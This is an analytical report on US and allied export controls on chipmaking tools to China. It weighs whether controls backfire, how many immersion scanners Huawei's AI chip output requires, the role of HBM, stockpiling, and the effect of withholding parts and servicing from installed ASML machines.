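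| Ion implanters | A growing market share | Unclear | Tavenner |
| Dry scanners | Volume production at SMEE | Overlay and speed slightly behind foreign rivals | 21世纪经济报道 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Five to 12 machines planned for 2026, in testing | A machine ready for volume production | The Straits Times; TrendForce |
| EUV scanners | A prototype that makes light | A machine that makes working chips | Köhler |
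| Inspection and mask making | Some domestic firms | The most advanced machines | McGuire |

### The argument that controls backfire

A fab manager normally has little reason to buy an unproven tool. One bad machine can spoil wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps, and the foreign supplier's machine is known to work. This keeps the domestic toolmaker from fixing its machine's faults, because it can't find them until a factory uses the machine in production.

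If an export control makes a foreign machine unavailable, or might do so next year, a factory manager has more reason to take the trouble of using a domestic one. The domestic toolmaker then gets revenue and, more importantly, regular fault reports from a working production line. These help it build a better version, which wins more orders. Meanwhile, the foreign toolmaker loses sales that would have helped pay for its own next machine. The control was meant to hold the domestic toolmaker back, but if this continues for long enough, it will have turned that company into a competitor.

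There is good evidence that the threat of export controls pushes Chinese chipmakers towards domestic tools. YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, and that it led to several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but the company had seen Washington cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and feared the same treatment. If fear alone can prompt a company to replace American tools, a government can't prevent this just by keeping its present controls narrow.

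Huawei has taken the same approach to lithography, investing in the suppliers of scanner parts and helping to get the finished machines into fabs. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan, who says that a prototype achieves nothing alone and that the work needs "a central orchestrating power" to bring vendors and customers together. US sanctions cut off Huawei's access to foreign chips and tools, which gave it a strong reason to take on that job.

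Chinese toolmakers have also grown quickly since the controls began. According to Rhodium, combined sales at the five largest listed firms grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before December 2024. Rhodium concludes that US controls have accelerated China's drive to make its own tools. CSIS put Chinese toolmakers' share of tool purchases in China at 9.6% in 2023 and cites another estimate of 15%. Jiwei's figure for 2025 is 23%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because CSIS includes foreign-owned fabs in China and Jiwei covers purchases by Chinese companies, but the difference is too large to be explained by method alone.

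That rise has other possible causes besides the controls. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes the toolmakers' growth to AI investment, new memory factories and the replacement of imports. Chipmaking tools are also in short supply worldwide, and a Chinese fab that faces a long wait for a foreign machine may buy a domestic one regardless of the controls.

### The reply: Beijing had already decided

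China's government called for self-sufficiency in chip technology in a 2006 plan, twelve years before the ZTE case. In 2015 it set targets for tools. Chinese firms were to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm by 2025. China was to produce its own immersion DUV scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. A state fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and another toolmaker, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first broad controls on tools.

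China began making immersion scanners in 2026, at least a year after the deadline it had set before the controls existed. The delay is some evidence against the view that the controls greatly sped up Chinese lithography. But official targets are often too ambitious, and the scanners might have come even later without the controls.

CSIS's best comparison is with solar cells. The machines that make silicon solar cells are similar in many ways to those that process silicon wafers for chips, but simpler, and Naura makes both. The United States put no export controls on the solar machines. Foreign firms sold them to China freely, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. CSIS says the biggest difference between the two industries is that chipmaking tools are far harder to build.

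The solar case shows that China can build its own tools even when foreign firms are willing to sell to it, and that free trade doesn't protect a foreign toolmaker's lead. But controls could still affect how quickly China develops other tools. Solar equipment was easy enough for Chinese firms to master while competing with imports. Losing imports might make much more difference for a lithography machine that no fab would willingly try while it could buy ASML's.

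Chinese firms can also learn from the foreign companies that sell to them. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese chipmakers plan factories, install machines and solve production problems, and CSIS's industry contacts said this sometimes included joint research on advanced processes. Chinese toolmakers could buy foreign parts and hire foreign consultants. Controls cut off this help but also give Chinese toolmakers new customers, so they could slow China's progress or speed it up, depending on which effect is larger.

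CSIS concludes that no American policy would persuade Beijing to give up its goal, so the United States should concentrate on making the goal expensive to reach. That is convincing about Beijing, but the argument that controls backfire by speeding up Chinese toolmaking is mostly about what chipmakers buy. A government can want domestic tools for twenty years while its chipmakers keep buying from ASML. YMTC changed its buying when it feared losing its suppliers.

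### Have foreign toolmakers lost money for research?

CSIS also tested the other half of the argument that controls backfire, which is that they cut foreign toolmakers' revenue. It collected company accounts for 2016 to 2024, with 2024 partly estimated. The combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year, even though controls were tightened several times over the period. ASML and the two leading Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also did better in China than elsewhere.

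CSIS added up research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers. Spending grew very fast after 2015 and continued to grow fast after 2022, though at a somewhat lower rate. If controls had set off the boom, we would expect slow growth before 2022 and fast growth afterward.

These figures show that American toolmakers did not lose their Chinese business between 2016 and 2024, but they can't show what would have happened without controls. CSIS thinks Chinese fabs were buying early, ahead of the next round of controls, so some of the revenue would otherwise have come in later years. Early buying of foreign machines or the loss of foreign help could also explain why growth slowed at Chinese toolmakers, but CSIS says its data can't determine which.

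The Chinese figures also leave out much of the country's work on lithography, where the controls are tightest, because SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries publish no such accounts. About 18% of Naura's revenue came from batteries and solar equipment rather than chipmaking tools.

The biggest limitation is that the controls of those years left most older-generation tools on sale. Chinese fabs that could not buy advanced machines bought large numbers of less advanced ones instead. The healthy revenues are therefore weak evidence of how a countrywide ban on immersion DUV scanners would affect sales, because it would remove many of the sales that made up for the earlier losses.

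China provided about 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, roughly half its share in 2025. The share may have fallen only because sales elsewhere grew faster. Still, if a ban now ended every Chinese sale and ASML found no other buyers, the company would lose about a sixth of its revenue.

It would probably lose less than that. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from the world's total demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. If Chinese fabs make fewer chips, fabs in Taiwan or South Korea need more machines to make up the difference. This reasoning holds well for advanced chips during a shortage of tools, but less well for ordinary chips, because few firms outside China want to invest in factories that would compete with heavily subsidised Chinese ones.

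### Tools China nearly has and tools it doesn't

Whether a control backfires depends heavily on how good China's own alternative is. The backfire argument is strongest for ordinary etchers, which fail the linchpin test anyway. Banning their export to China would give AMEC and Naura revenue and experience.

No Chinese company has an EUV machine to sell yet, so China's chipmakers can't provide a domestic supplier with revenue or reports of faults found in production. Until one does, the project depends on money from the state and Huawei, which have both funded it generously for years. A ban can still add urgency, but CSIS judges that the Chinese industry was already close to the limit of how much investment it could use well.

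Immersion DUV lies between the two, and it is the tool that the MATCH Act's supporters and critics disagree about most. Rohmund sees no benefit in wider controls on DUV and says they would only speed up Chinese innovation. Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports a similar view, that ASML's dominance is safe from the Chinese scanners unless the United States steps in. Zeiss has an obvious interest here as ASML's lens supplier, but the mechanism is plausible, because a ban would force a fab manager who now treats the Chinese scanner as an experiment to make it work.

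Supporters of a ban can answer that SMIC, Huawei and the government are already pushing the Chinese scanner hard, even though ASML's machines are still on sale. A ban would add to that pressure, but it would also take away the machines Chinese fabs depend on in the meantime. About 20 domestic scanners are due in 2027, and none has yet been proven in production, so the fabs would at first lose much more than domestic scanners could replace. That gap would narrow as the Chinese machine improves, and by 2032 a ban might mainly help Aishengna.

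### Britain's textile machines

Critics of export controls sometimes point to Britain, which tried for about seventy years to keep its textile machinery from other countries. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and it later extended the ban to other machines. Separate laws forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad.

Skilled workers took British textile technology abroad despite Britain's bans on their emigration and on machinery exports. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and within about a year had British-type spinning machines running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his family's firm became one of the largest engineering businesses in Europe. Britain lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and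 the machinery ban in 1843. By then foreign workshops were making many of the machines, and British machine builders complained that the law only lost them customers.

The comparison with Slater fits simpler tools best. One trained person could fully understand a spinning frame, and local carpenters and smiths could make the parts. An ordinary etcher is far more complicated, but Chinese engineers have mastered it too. Many parts of an EUV scanner come from suppliers with decades of experience in making that one component, and no one person could memorize everything they know. The Shenzhen prototype, built by a team that includes former ASML employees, has produced EUV light but no chips.

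Britain's experience is still a warning that people can take technical knowledge abroad. Its emigration laws were hard to enforce, and modern ones would be harder. CSIS cites a Dutch newspaper report that an employee who stole ASML's secrets went on to work for Huawei. It is also hard to say how badly the British policy failed. Other countries got the machines, but Britain led the world in cotton for most of the period, and nobody can know how much sooner its rivals would have caught up if they could have bought the machines freely.

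### Denying components to Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers often need foreign parts to turn new orders into working machines, so the argument that controls backfire often depends on whether they can get those parts. If governments ban the finished machine but allow the parts, the foreign toolmaker loses the sale, and its Chinese competitor gains the customer and can buy the parts it needs to build the machine. CSIS therefore thinks half measures are the worst choice, with nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. In its interpretation, the American and Dutch controls of 2018–2020 made China more eager to have its own tools while leaving Chinese toolmakers free to buy foreign parts and advice. The broader controls of 2022 and 2023 began to cut off that help.

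Some of Yuliangsheng's new prototype immersion scanners use foreign projection lenses and light sources, which export controls could deny. The lenses are reportedly from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so they may have come from China's second-hand market. ASML's Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the market for DUV light sources.

Rhodium doubts that cutting off American parts will slow Chinese toolmakers much. In December 2024 BIS put nearly every prominent Chinese toolmaker except AMEC on the Entity List, but these companies had spent years stockpiling components and finding suppliers outside the United States. Controls on components can also backfire, because a ban on foreign lenses creates a market for Chinese ones. Huawei's investment arm has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and RSLaser, which makes light sources. RSLaser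 has reportedly supplied sources for SMEE's older scanners and for the immersion scanner that SMEE is testing with customers.

If more than 90% of the key parts in SMEE's dry scanners are now Chinese, that suggests China can eventually replace foreign parts. The parts of an immersion scanner are harder to make, and the lens is probably the hardest. If Yuliangsheng really depends on second-hand Zeiss lenses, the number of old scanners it can strip for them will limit its output until a Chinese lens is good enough. A new ban on lenses would change little, since Zeiss already refuses to sell them. A ban on light sources could have more effect, but only if Japan applied it to Gigaphoton as well.

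## Do controls still help when China already owns the tool?

Once a country owns a few machines of a given type, banning further sales can't stop it from doing what those machines do. ASML sold China immersion DUV scanners for years, and SMIC now uses them to make AI chips for Huawei. But a chip factory also needs enough machines, good yields and access to newer models, and supplier countries can still limit these. They kept EUV scanners out of China from the start.

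### EUV: withheld before the first delivery

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV exports to China. Chipmakers were just starting to use EUV in commercial production then, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) points out that the ban has held.

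SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest AI chips fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, because SMIC can't get far past 5 nm without EUV. McGuire says China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and three by late 2025.

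The lack of EUV is probably only part of the reason, because SMIC is also cut off from advanced American etching and deposition tools, which McGuire lists alongside EUV as obstacles at 5 nm. Still, SMIC would be very unlikely to expose a layer up to four times if it could buy a machine that needs only one exposure.

Even one delivered EUV scanner would also have given Chinese engineers something to copy. The AI Futures Project notes that China's EUV project has about 100 recent graduates reverse-engineering components. Chinese firms can also learn from the DUV machines they already own by taking them apart. IAPS judges that controls have been most effective on tools that never reached China.

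### Immersion DUV: sold first, restricted later

By McGuire's count, China bought 15–20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. The AI Futures Project puts the total for 2021 to 2024 at about 180 "DUV machines". That total must count only immersion scanners, since ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone and sold most of them to China. Subtracting McGuire's figures for the other three years leaves 50–60 for 2023.

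Export controls kept ASML's newer models out of China, but Chinese fabs bought more of the next-best one as the rules tightened. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped exports to China of the company's three best immersion models, which can make 5 nm chips. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. That model can make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently, and the United States required a licence for it only at certain advanced fabs.

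There is no public count of the immersion scanners China bought in 2025 or 2026. ASML expects to ship about 130 worldwide in 2026, the same as in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*). China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*), and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). If China's share of immersion scanners falls in proportion, it bought roughly 70 in 2025 and will buy roughly 50 in 2026. Those estimates may be too low, because growing EUV sales shrink China's share of revenue even if it buys as many DUV machines as before.

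| Year | China's share of ASML's immersion scanners | Scanners bought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No figure | 15–20 | McGuire |
| 2022 | 26% | 15–20 | House Select Committee on the CCP; McGuire |
| 2023 | 45% | 50–60, by subtraction | House Select Committee on the CCP; AI Futures Project |
| 2024 | 70% | About 90 | House Select Committee on the CCP; McGuire |
| 2025 | No figure | Perhaps 70 | Estimated from ASML's sales |
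| 2026 | No figure | Perhaps 50 | Estimated from ASML's sales |

That makes about 300 scanners in six years, on top of any that China bought before 2021 or from Nikon. ASML's China head told TMTPost (2023) that the company had almost 1,400 machines in the country, but that much larger figure covers every type of ASML machine.

### From machines to chips

A simple model shows what a control can still change:

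machines next year = machines this year − retirements + imports + domestic output

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ lithography passes per wafer

good chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

A sales ban reduces the number of tools China imports. Withholding newer models keeps its fabs' yield and hourly wafer output lower, and the lack of EUV means they need more patterning passes. Cutting off parts and support would reduce the hours that tools already in China can run, and eventually lead fabs to retire more of them.

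A sales ban works slowly. Suppose China has 300 immersion scanners at the end of 2026, retires none, imports 50 a year and makes 20 a year itself, which is the domestic target for 2027. It would have 370 at the end of 2027 and 580 at the end of 2030. Without imports, it would have 320 and 380 on those dates. The ban would leave the fleet about 14% smaller after one year and about a third smaller after four, but still growing.

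### Twenty more scanners or a better yield?

Suppose, for illustration, that a chipmaker has 40 immersion scanners making 7 nm chips and runs each for 500 of the roughly 730 hours in a month. The American Enterprise Institute gives a speed of 275–330 wafers per hour for the NXT:1980 class, and this example uses 275. The institute also says that a 7 nm wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which take two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. That makes roughly 100 passes per wafer.

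Each scanner then completes 275 × 500 ÷ 100 = 1,375 wafers a month, and the 40 together complete 55,000. A real fab would complete more wafers per immersion scanner, because it prints the coarser layers on cheaper dry machines. This total is still close to an outside estimate of SMIC's capacity. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

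Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 400 mm² each. About 140 such dies fit on a wafer. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, then:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone chip, assuming a 70% yield. That implies 0.0026 defects per mm², at which a 400 mm² die would yield 35% and an 800 mm² die only 12%.

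If one wafer in 20 goes to Ascend dies, the chipmaker gets 55,000 ÷ 20 × 140 × 0.35 = about 135,000 good dies a month, or 1.6 million a year. The one-in-20 share is an assumption that makes the total match Huawei's plan for 2026. That plan was for about 1.6 million dies, up from at most 1 million in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

| Case | Scanners | Wafers per month, all chips | Yield | Good Ascend dies per year |
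|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 55,000 | 35% | 1.6 million |
| 20 more scanners | 60 | 82,500 | 35% | 2.4 million |
| Better yield | 40 | 55,000 | 52.5% | 2.4 million |
| Both | 60 | 82,500 | 52.5% | 3.6 million |

For a chipmaker with 40 scanners, 20 more would increase output by half. Raising the yield from 35% to 52.5% would have the same effect, but would require cutting the number of defects by nearly 40%. For a chipmaker with 300 scanners, another 20 would add less than 7%, the same as raising the yield from 35% to a little over 37%.

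Low yields leave a lot of room for improvement. Going from 20% to 30% increases output by half, while going from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth. Huawei has already found one way to raise its yield without new machines. Its previous AI chip used two dies of about 665 mm², and Epoch thinks Huawei chose smaller ones for the Ascend 950 mainly because more of them would work. At the same defect rate, the smaller dies raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

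JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Engineers who change an early step may therefore wait most of a year to see how the finished chips turn out. Inspection tools shorten that wait, so controls on them could reduce China's chip output as much as controls on scanners.

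### How many AI chips does China make?

Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Its 2026 estimate for Huawei is about twice the number of Ascends that 1.6 million dies would allow, so Huawei seems on course to exceed its earlier plan.

Nvidia's chips are also much faster. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates, it makes no more than 6% as much. The practical gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature.

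The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar estimate. On assumptions that favour Huawei, it puts the company's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation gives less than 1%, but it compares a single Huawei model with all American-designed chips. Epoch's estimate includes chips that use foreign memory. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This is close to the 1–2% that IAPS gives for Chinese production in 2026.

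Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing output, which would put the whole country's output at nearly 5% of Nvidia's.

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that China could narrow the gap by using weaker chips in large numbers. These chips need more electricity for the same work, but China is adding energy sources ten times faster than the United States. Huawei plans to sell systems that link 8,192 chips. This strategy depends heavily on how many chips China can make, which immersion scanners help to determine.

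### Does China already have enough scanners?

The American Enterprise Institute's April 2026 report makes the most detailed case that the immersion machines are a threat. It calculates that one scanner can perform 2.4 million passes a year, and that the 90 or so China bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers. It concludes that China's whole fleet of several hundred can "almost certainly" print Huawei's 1.6 million dies. It recommends banning further sales of capable machines to anyone in China and ending support for those already there.

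The wafer estimate looks too high. A scanner makes 2.4 million passes a year only if it runs at full speed every hour, and even then 90 scanners at 100 passes per wafer would complete about 2.2 million wafers. At 500 working hours a month, they would complete about 1.5 million. The conclusion about Huawei still holds by a wide margin, because 1.6 million good dies at a 35% yield take about 33,000 wafers, which two scanners could process in a year.

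This result supports the argument against a sales ban as much as it supports the institute's. If the work of two scanners can meet Huawei's plan, refusing to sell the next 50 won't stop it. The institute warns that China's existing scanners could run indefinitely if ASML keeps maintaining them.

The case for a sales ban is stronger if the worry is that China will catch up with Nvidia. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with Ascend 950s, Huawei would need about 46 million chips, or 92 million good dies. On the assumptions above, that would take about 114 scanners doing nothing else, or 200 if the yield were 20%. Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100s' worth of computing power in 2028, and matching that would take about 500 scanners at a 35% yield. Better designs would not lower these numbers much. Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' performance by 2028, but SMIC's next process is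 only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each chip.

These rough numbers suggest China has plenty of scanners for its present AI chip production but too few to keep up with Nvidia as it advances.

The AI Futures Project goes further and says that China can't expand 7 nm production without imported scanners until its own are good enough, which the project expects around the mid-2030s. That may be true of 7 nm chips as a whole, but SMIC can still make more AI chips by giving them a larger share of its wafers. Going from one wafer in 20 to one in 10 would double the number of Ascend dies. The phone chips that now compete for those wafers are easier to give up than they might seem, because the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo can still have their chips made at TSMC, as Patel and colleagues point out.

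Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML scanners with wafer stages, optics and sensors obtained through unofficial channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. These upgrades weaken a control on newer models, though an upgraded scanner probably doesn't match a new one.

### Is memory the real limit?

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep its processor supplied with data. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that HBM, rather than SMIC's capacity, would limit Huawei's chip output from then on. China had obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's older 910C chips. They expected this stock to run out and China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could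 have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

Huawei did better than that forecast. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips in 2026 includes 750,000 with a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. Huawei designed the chips with slower memory for processing a user's prompt, which depends less on fast memory than generating the answer does. Most of the other chips use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China.

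Epoch still considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on China's AI chip output in 2026. If so, neither another scanner nor a better yield at SMIC would increase the number of finished AI chips this year.

That may change soon. Epoch expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to be 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but 11 times in 2028. A scanner that China buys now will still be working in 2028. But Epoch expects the next big constraint to be the performance of each chip, which depends more on EUV than on the number of immersion machines. SMIC's wafer output would become the limit mainly if Huawei put more silicon into each chip for the same amount of memory.

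For now, the tools for making HBM look like a better target. CXMT already had capacity for about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in 2025, but it lacked the equipment to convert those lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues think well-chosen controls could slow the conversion "massively". At the time, CXMT could still buy leading tools from Japanese suppliers for the vertical wiring in HBM stacks.

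A ban on immersion scanners would affect memory too. James reports that ASML's chief executive has said memory makers are replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures. CXMT can't buy EUV machines, so it will need more immersion scanners to keep up.

### The cost to ordinary chips

Most of China's immersion scanners probably have nothing to do with AI. The NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips, but it is also a standard machine for making older types of chip. Che and Cao report in *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* that when Washington moved to restrict the machine in 2023, analysts thought strict enforcement could also hold back China's expansion in ordinary chips.

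The American Enterprise Institute recommends performance limits that would spare some ordinary production. But any limit strict enough to prevent 7 nm chips would have to cover the NXT:1980i, so a fab that makes chips for cars would lose access to that machine too.

Supporters of a ban answer that nobody can rely on a buyer's stated purpose. McGuire says that SMIC publicly describes new fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28 nm projects, while evidence suggests it is pushing them well below that. This is a good reason to distrust sales to SMIC's affiliates, but a weaker one to stop sales to every fab in China, particularly when so few scanners are enough for Huawei's present output. How much harm to ordinary chipmaking is acceptable depends on when the ban is meant to limit China's AI chips. It would do little over the next year or two but could do much more in the 2030s.

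### The rush before a ban

HBM is the clearest case of buyers stocking up before a control. Press reports had been predicting the controls for months when BIS announced them on 2 December 2024, and full compliance wasn't required until 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those two dates, more than half of all the foreign HBM China obtained.

Something similar happened with scanners, over a longer period. Allied governments took 9–11 months to follow the American tool controls of October 2022, and even then left the NXT:1980i largely available. The 90 scanners that China bought in 2024 equal about five years of purchases at the 2021–22 rate. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because China was building many new fabs.

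A stockpile of scanners is worse for the governments imposing the controls than a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each HBM stack goes into one chip, and Epoch expects China's reserve to run out in 2026. CNAS says a scanner can keep printing wafers for up to 30 years with ASML's support.

Chinese fabs have had plenty of warning of the MATCH Act, but ASML's sales don't yet show a rush to buy like the one in 2024. China accounted for about 14% of sales in the second quarter, and ASML's forecast of 20% for the whole year implies a higher share later on. ASML's chief executive attributes the Chinese demand to new fabs. ASML's output also limits stockpiling. The company expects to ship no more immersion scanners in 2026 than in 2025, so Chinese fabs can get extra machines only if other customers take fewer.

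Stockpiling usually delays a ban's effect rather than cancelling it. If advance warning lets Chinese fabs buy 50 extra scanners, and they would otherwise have bought 50 a year, the ban takes effect about a year late. That year is a small loss if Chinese-made scanners are not ready for large-scale 7 nm production until about 2035, as the AI Futures Project expects. If they are ready by 2030, the year is a much larger share of the time the ban could have gained.

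## Can denying parts and service idle machines already installed?

A lithography scanner can print wafers for decades, but only with continued repairs. Supplier countries could therefore degrade the machines China already owns by withholding parts and service, whereas a sales ban doesn't affect those machines. The evidence suggests that output would fall gradually rather than stop, although no government has yet tried a full cut-off of parts and service for lithography machines.

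### What keeps a machine running

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk. The American Enterprise Institute reports that DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. An idle scanner can hold up the whole production line, so parts have to arrive fast. ASML says on its *Customer Support* page that it fills more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours and stores spares near its customers' machines.

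Some of this work depends on the manufacturer much more than the rest. An etcher mostly needs new parts, because its plasma slowly erodes the inside of the chamber and the chuck that holds the wafer wears out. A fab's own technicians can learn to fit a new chuck, but finding a company that makes good ones is harder.

Calibrating a scanner is more difficult. In an immersion machine, two stages carry wafers under the lens at high speed, and each must be positioned to within a nanometre. A Guangdong columnist quoted by Asia Times warns that a tiny misalignment can set off a chain of errors, and that removing a stage without factory calibration can do serious damage. The manufacturer also writes the control software, so a fab that loses support gets no more official updates.

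### Who may service what

Since October 2022, US rules have barred "US persons" from servicing any equipment at an advanced Chinese fab without a licence. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. McGuire says the companies ended both visits and remote support. In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands.

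Dutch rules apply to what the engineer supplies rather than to the engineer. In *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (Dassen and Klever, 2024), Dassen, a member of parliament, asked about spare parts for ASML machines in China. Klever, then the trade minister, replied that exporters need a licence for parts, software and technology specially designed for the controlled machines. Officials judge each application by the goods, the stated use and the user, and Klever stressed that a licence requirement doesn't mean the licence will be refused.

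These rules took effect in September 2023 for the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners. A year later the Dutch government added the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The rules now cover the model that Chinese fabs bought in large numbers in 2024.

Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that by April 2024 Washington was urging the Dutch to end the servicing of sensitive machines sold before the Dutch controls. In August, Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would let the licences for servicing ASML's best immersion machines expire at the end of the year. Less than two weeks later, the Dutch foreign ministry said it planned no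 extra restrictions on servicing, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

As of June 2026, Dutch officials still decided case by case and applied the same rules to every country, Sjoerdsma told parliament in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026). The MATCH Act would make refusal the norm for servicing advanced Chinese fabs, and the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

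The rules alone don't show how often Dutch officials approve these licences. McGuire reported in November 2025 that allied firms still had staff at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, so much of the work must either be licensed or not need a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Japan also requires licences rather than imposing an embargo, and Tokyo Electron still services etching and deposition tools at advanced Chinese fabs.

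ASML may do basic maintenance but not upgrades that substantially improve a machine's performance, according to Tom's Hardware. On American parts, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2024, "We can service them, but not with U.S. content", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. He added that this affected only a limited number of machines.

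### How long would the machines last?

The shortest estimate is a year. ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts expect all the affected tools to be inoperable within that time, but it doesn't give their reasoning, and its own view is that Chinese fabs would not stop abruptly.

*Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, published by Tom's Hardware in August 2024, similarly warned that ASML's advanced DUV tools "may become inoperable next year". The service licences were due to expire at the end of 2024, so "next year" may have referred to when support would end rather than how long a machine lasts without it.

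Maintenance schedules might explain the one-year figure. Photonics Media (2020) described a Cymer light source for immersion scanners that can run for a year between scheduled maintenance. If a fab couldn't do any of this work itself, its scanners would probably start to falter within about a year. But a machine doesn't necessarily fail when it misses a service, and the estimate also assumes that only the manufacturer can do the work.

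McGuire thinks China likely couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. But in recommending a ban on servicing, McGuire predicts only that China's advanced chipmaking would "degrade". Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) similarly argues that the MATCH Act's limits on servicing matter more than its sales ban, because without service China's ASML machines would become "a depreciating asset". None of these forecasts includes a failure rate.

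### The light source

An immersion scanner gets its 193 nm light from an argon fluoride laser. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists create 'breakthrough' solid-state DUV laser light source for chipmaking tools* explains how the laser works. A chamber holds argon, fluorine and a third gas such as neon. A high-voltage pulse makes argon and fluorine atoms join briefly into an unstable molecule, which gives off a 193 nm photon as it breaks up.

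Conventional immersion light sources fire up to 6,000 pulses a second, according to Wakana, who describes a newer model from the Japanese firm Gigaphoton that reaches 6,750. A source firing 6,000 pulses a second throughout 500 working hours a month would produce about 130 billion pulses a year.

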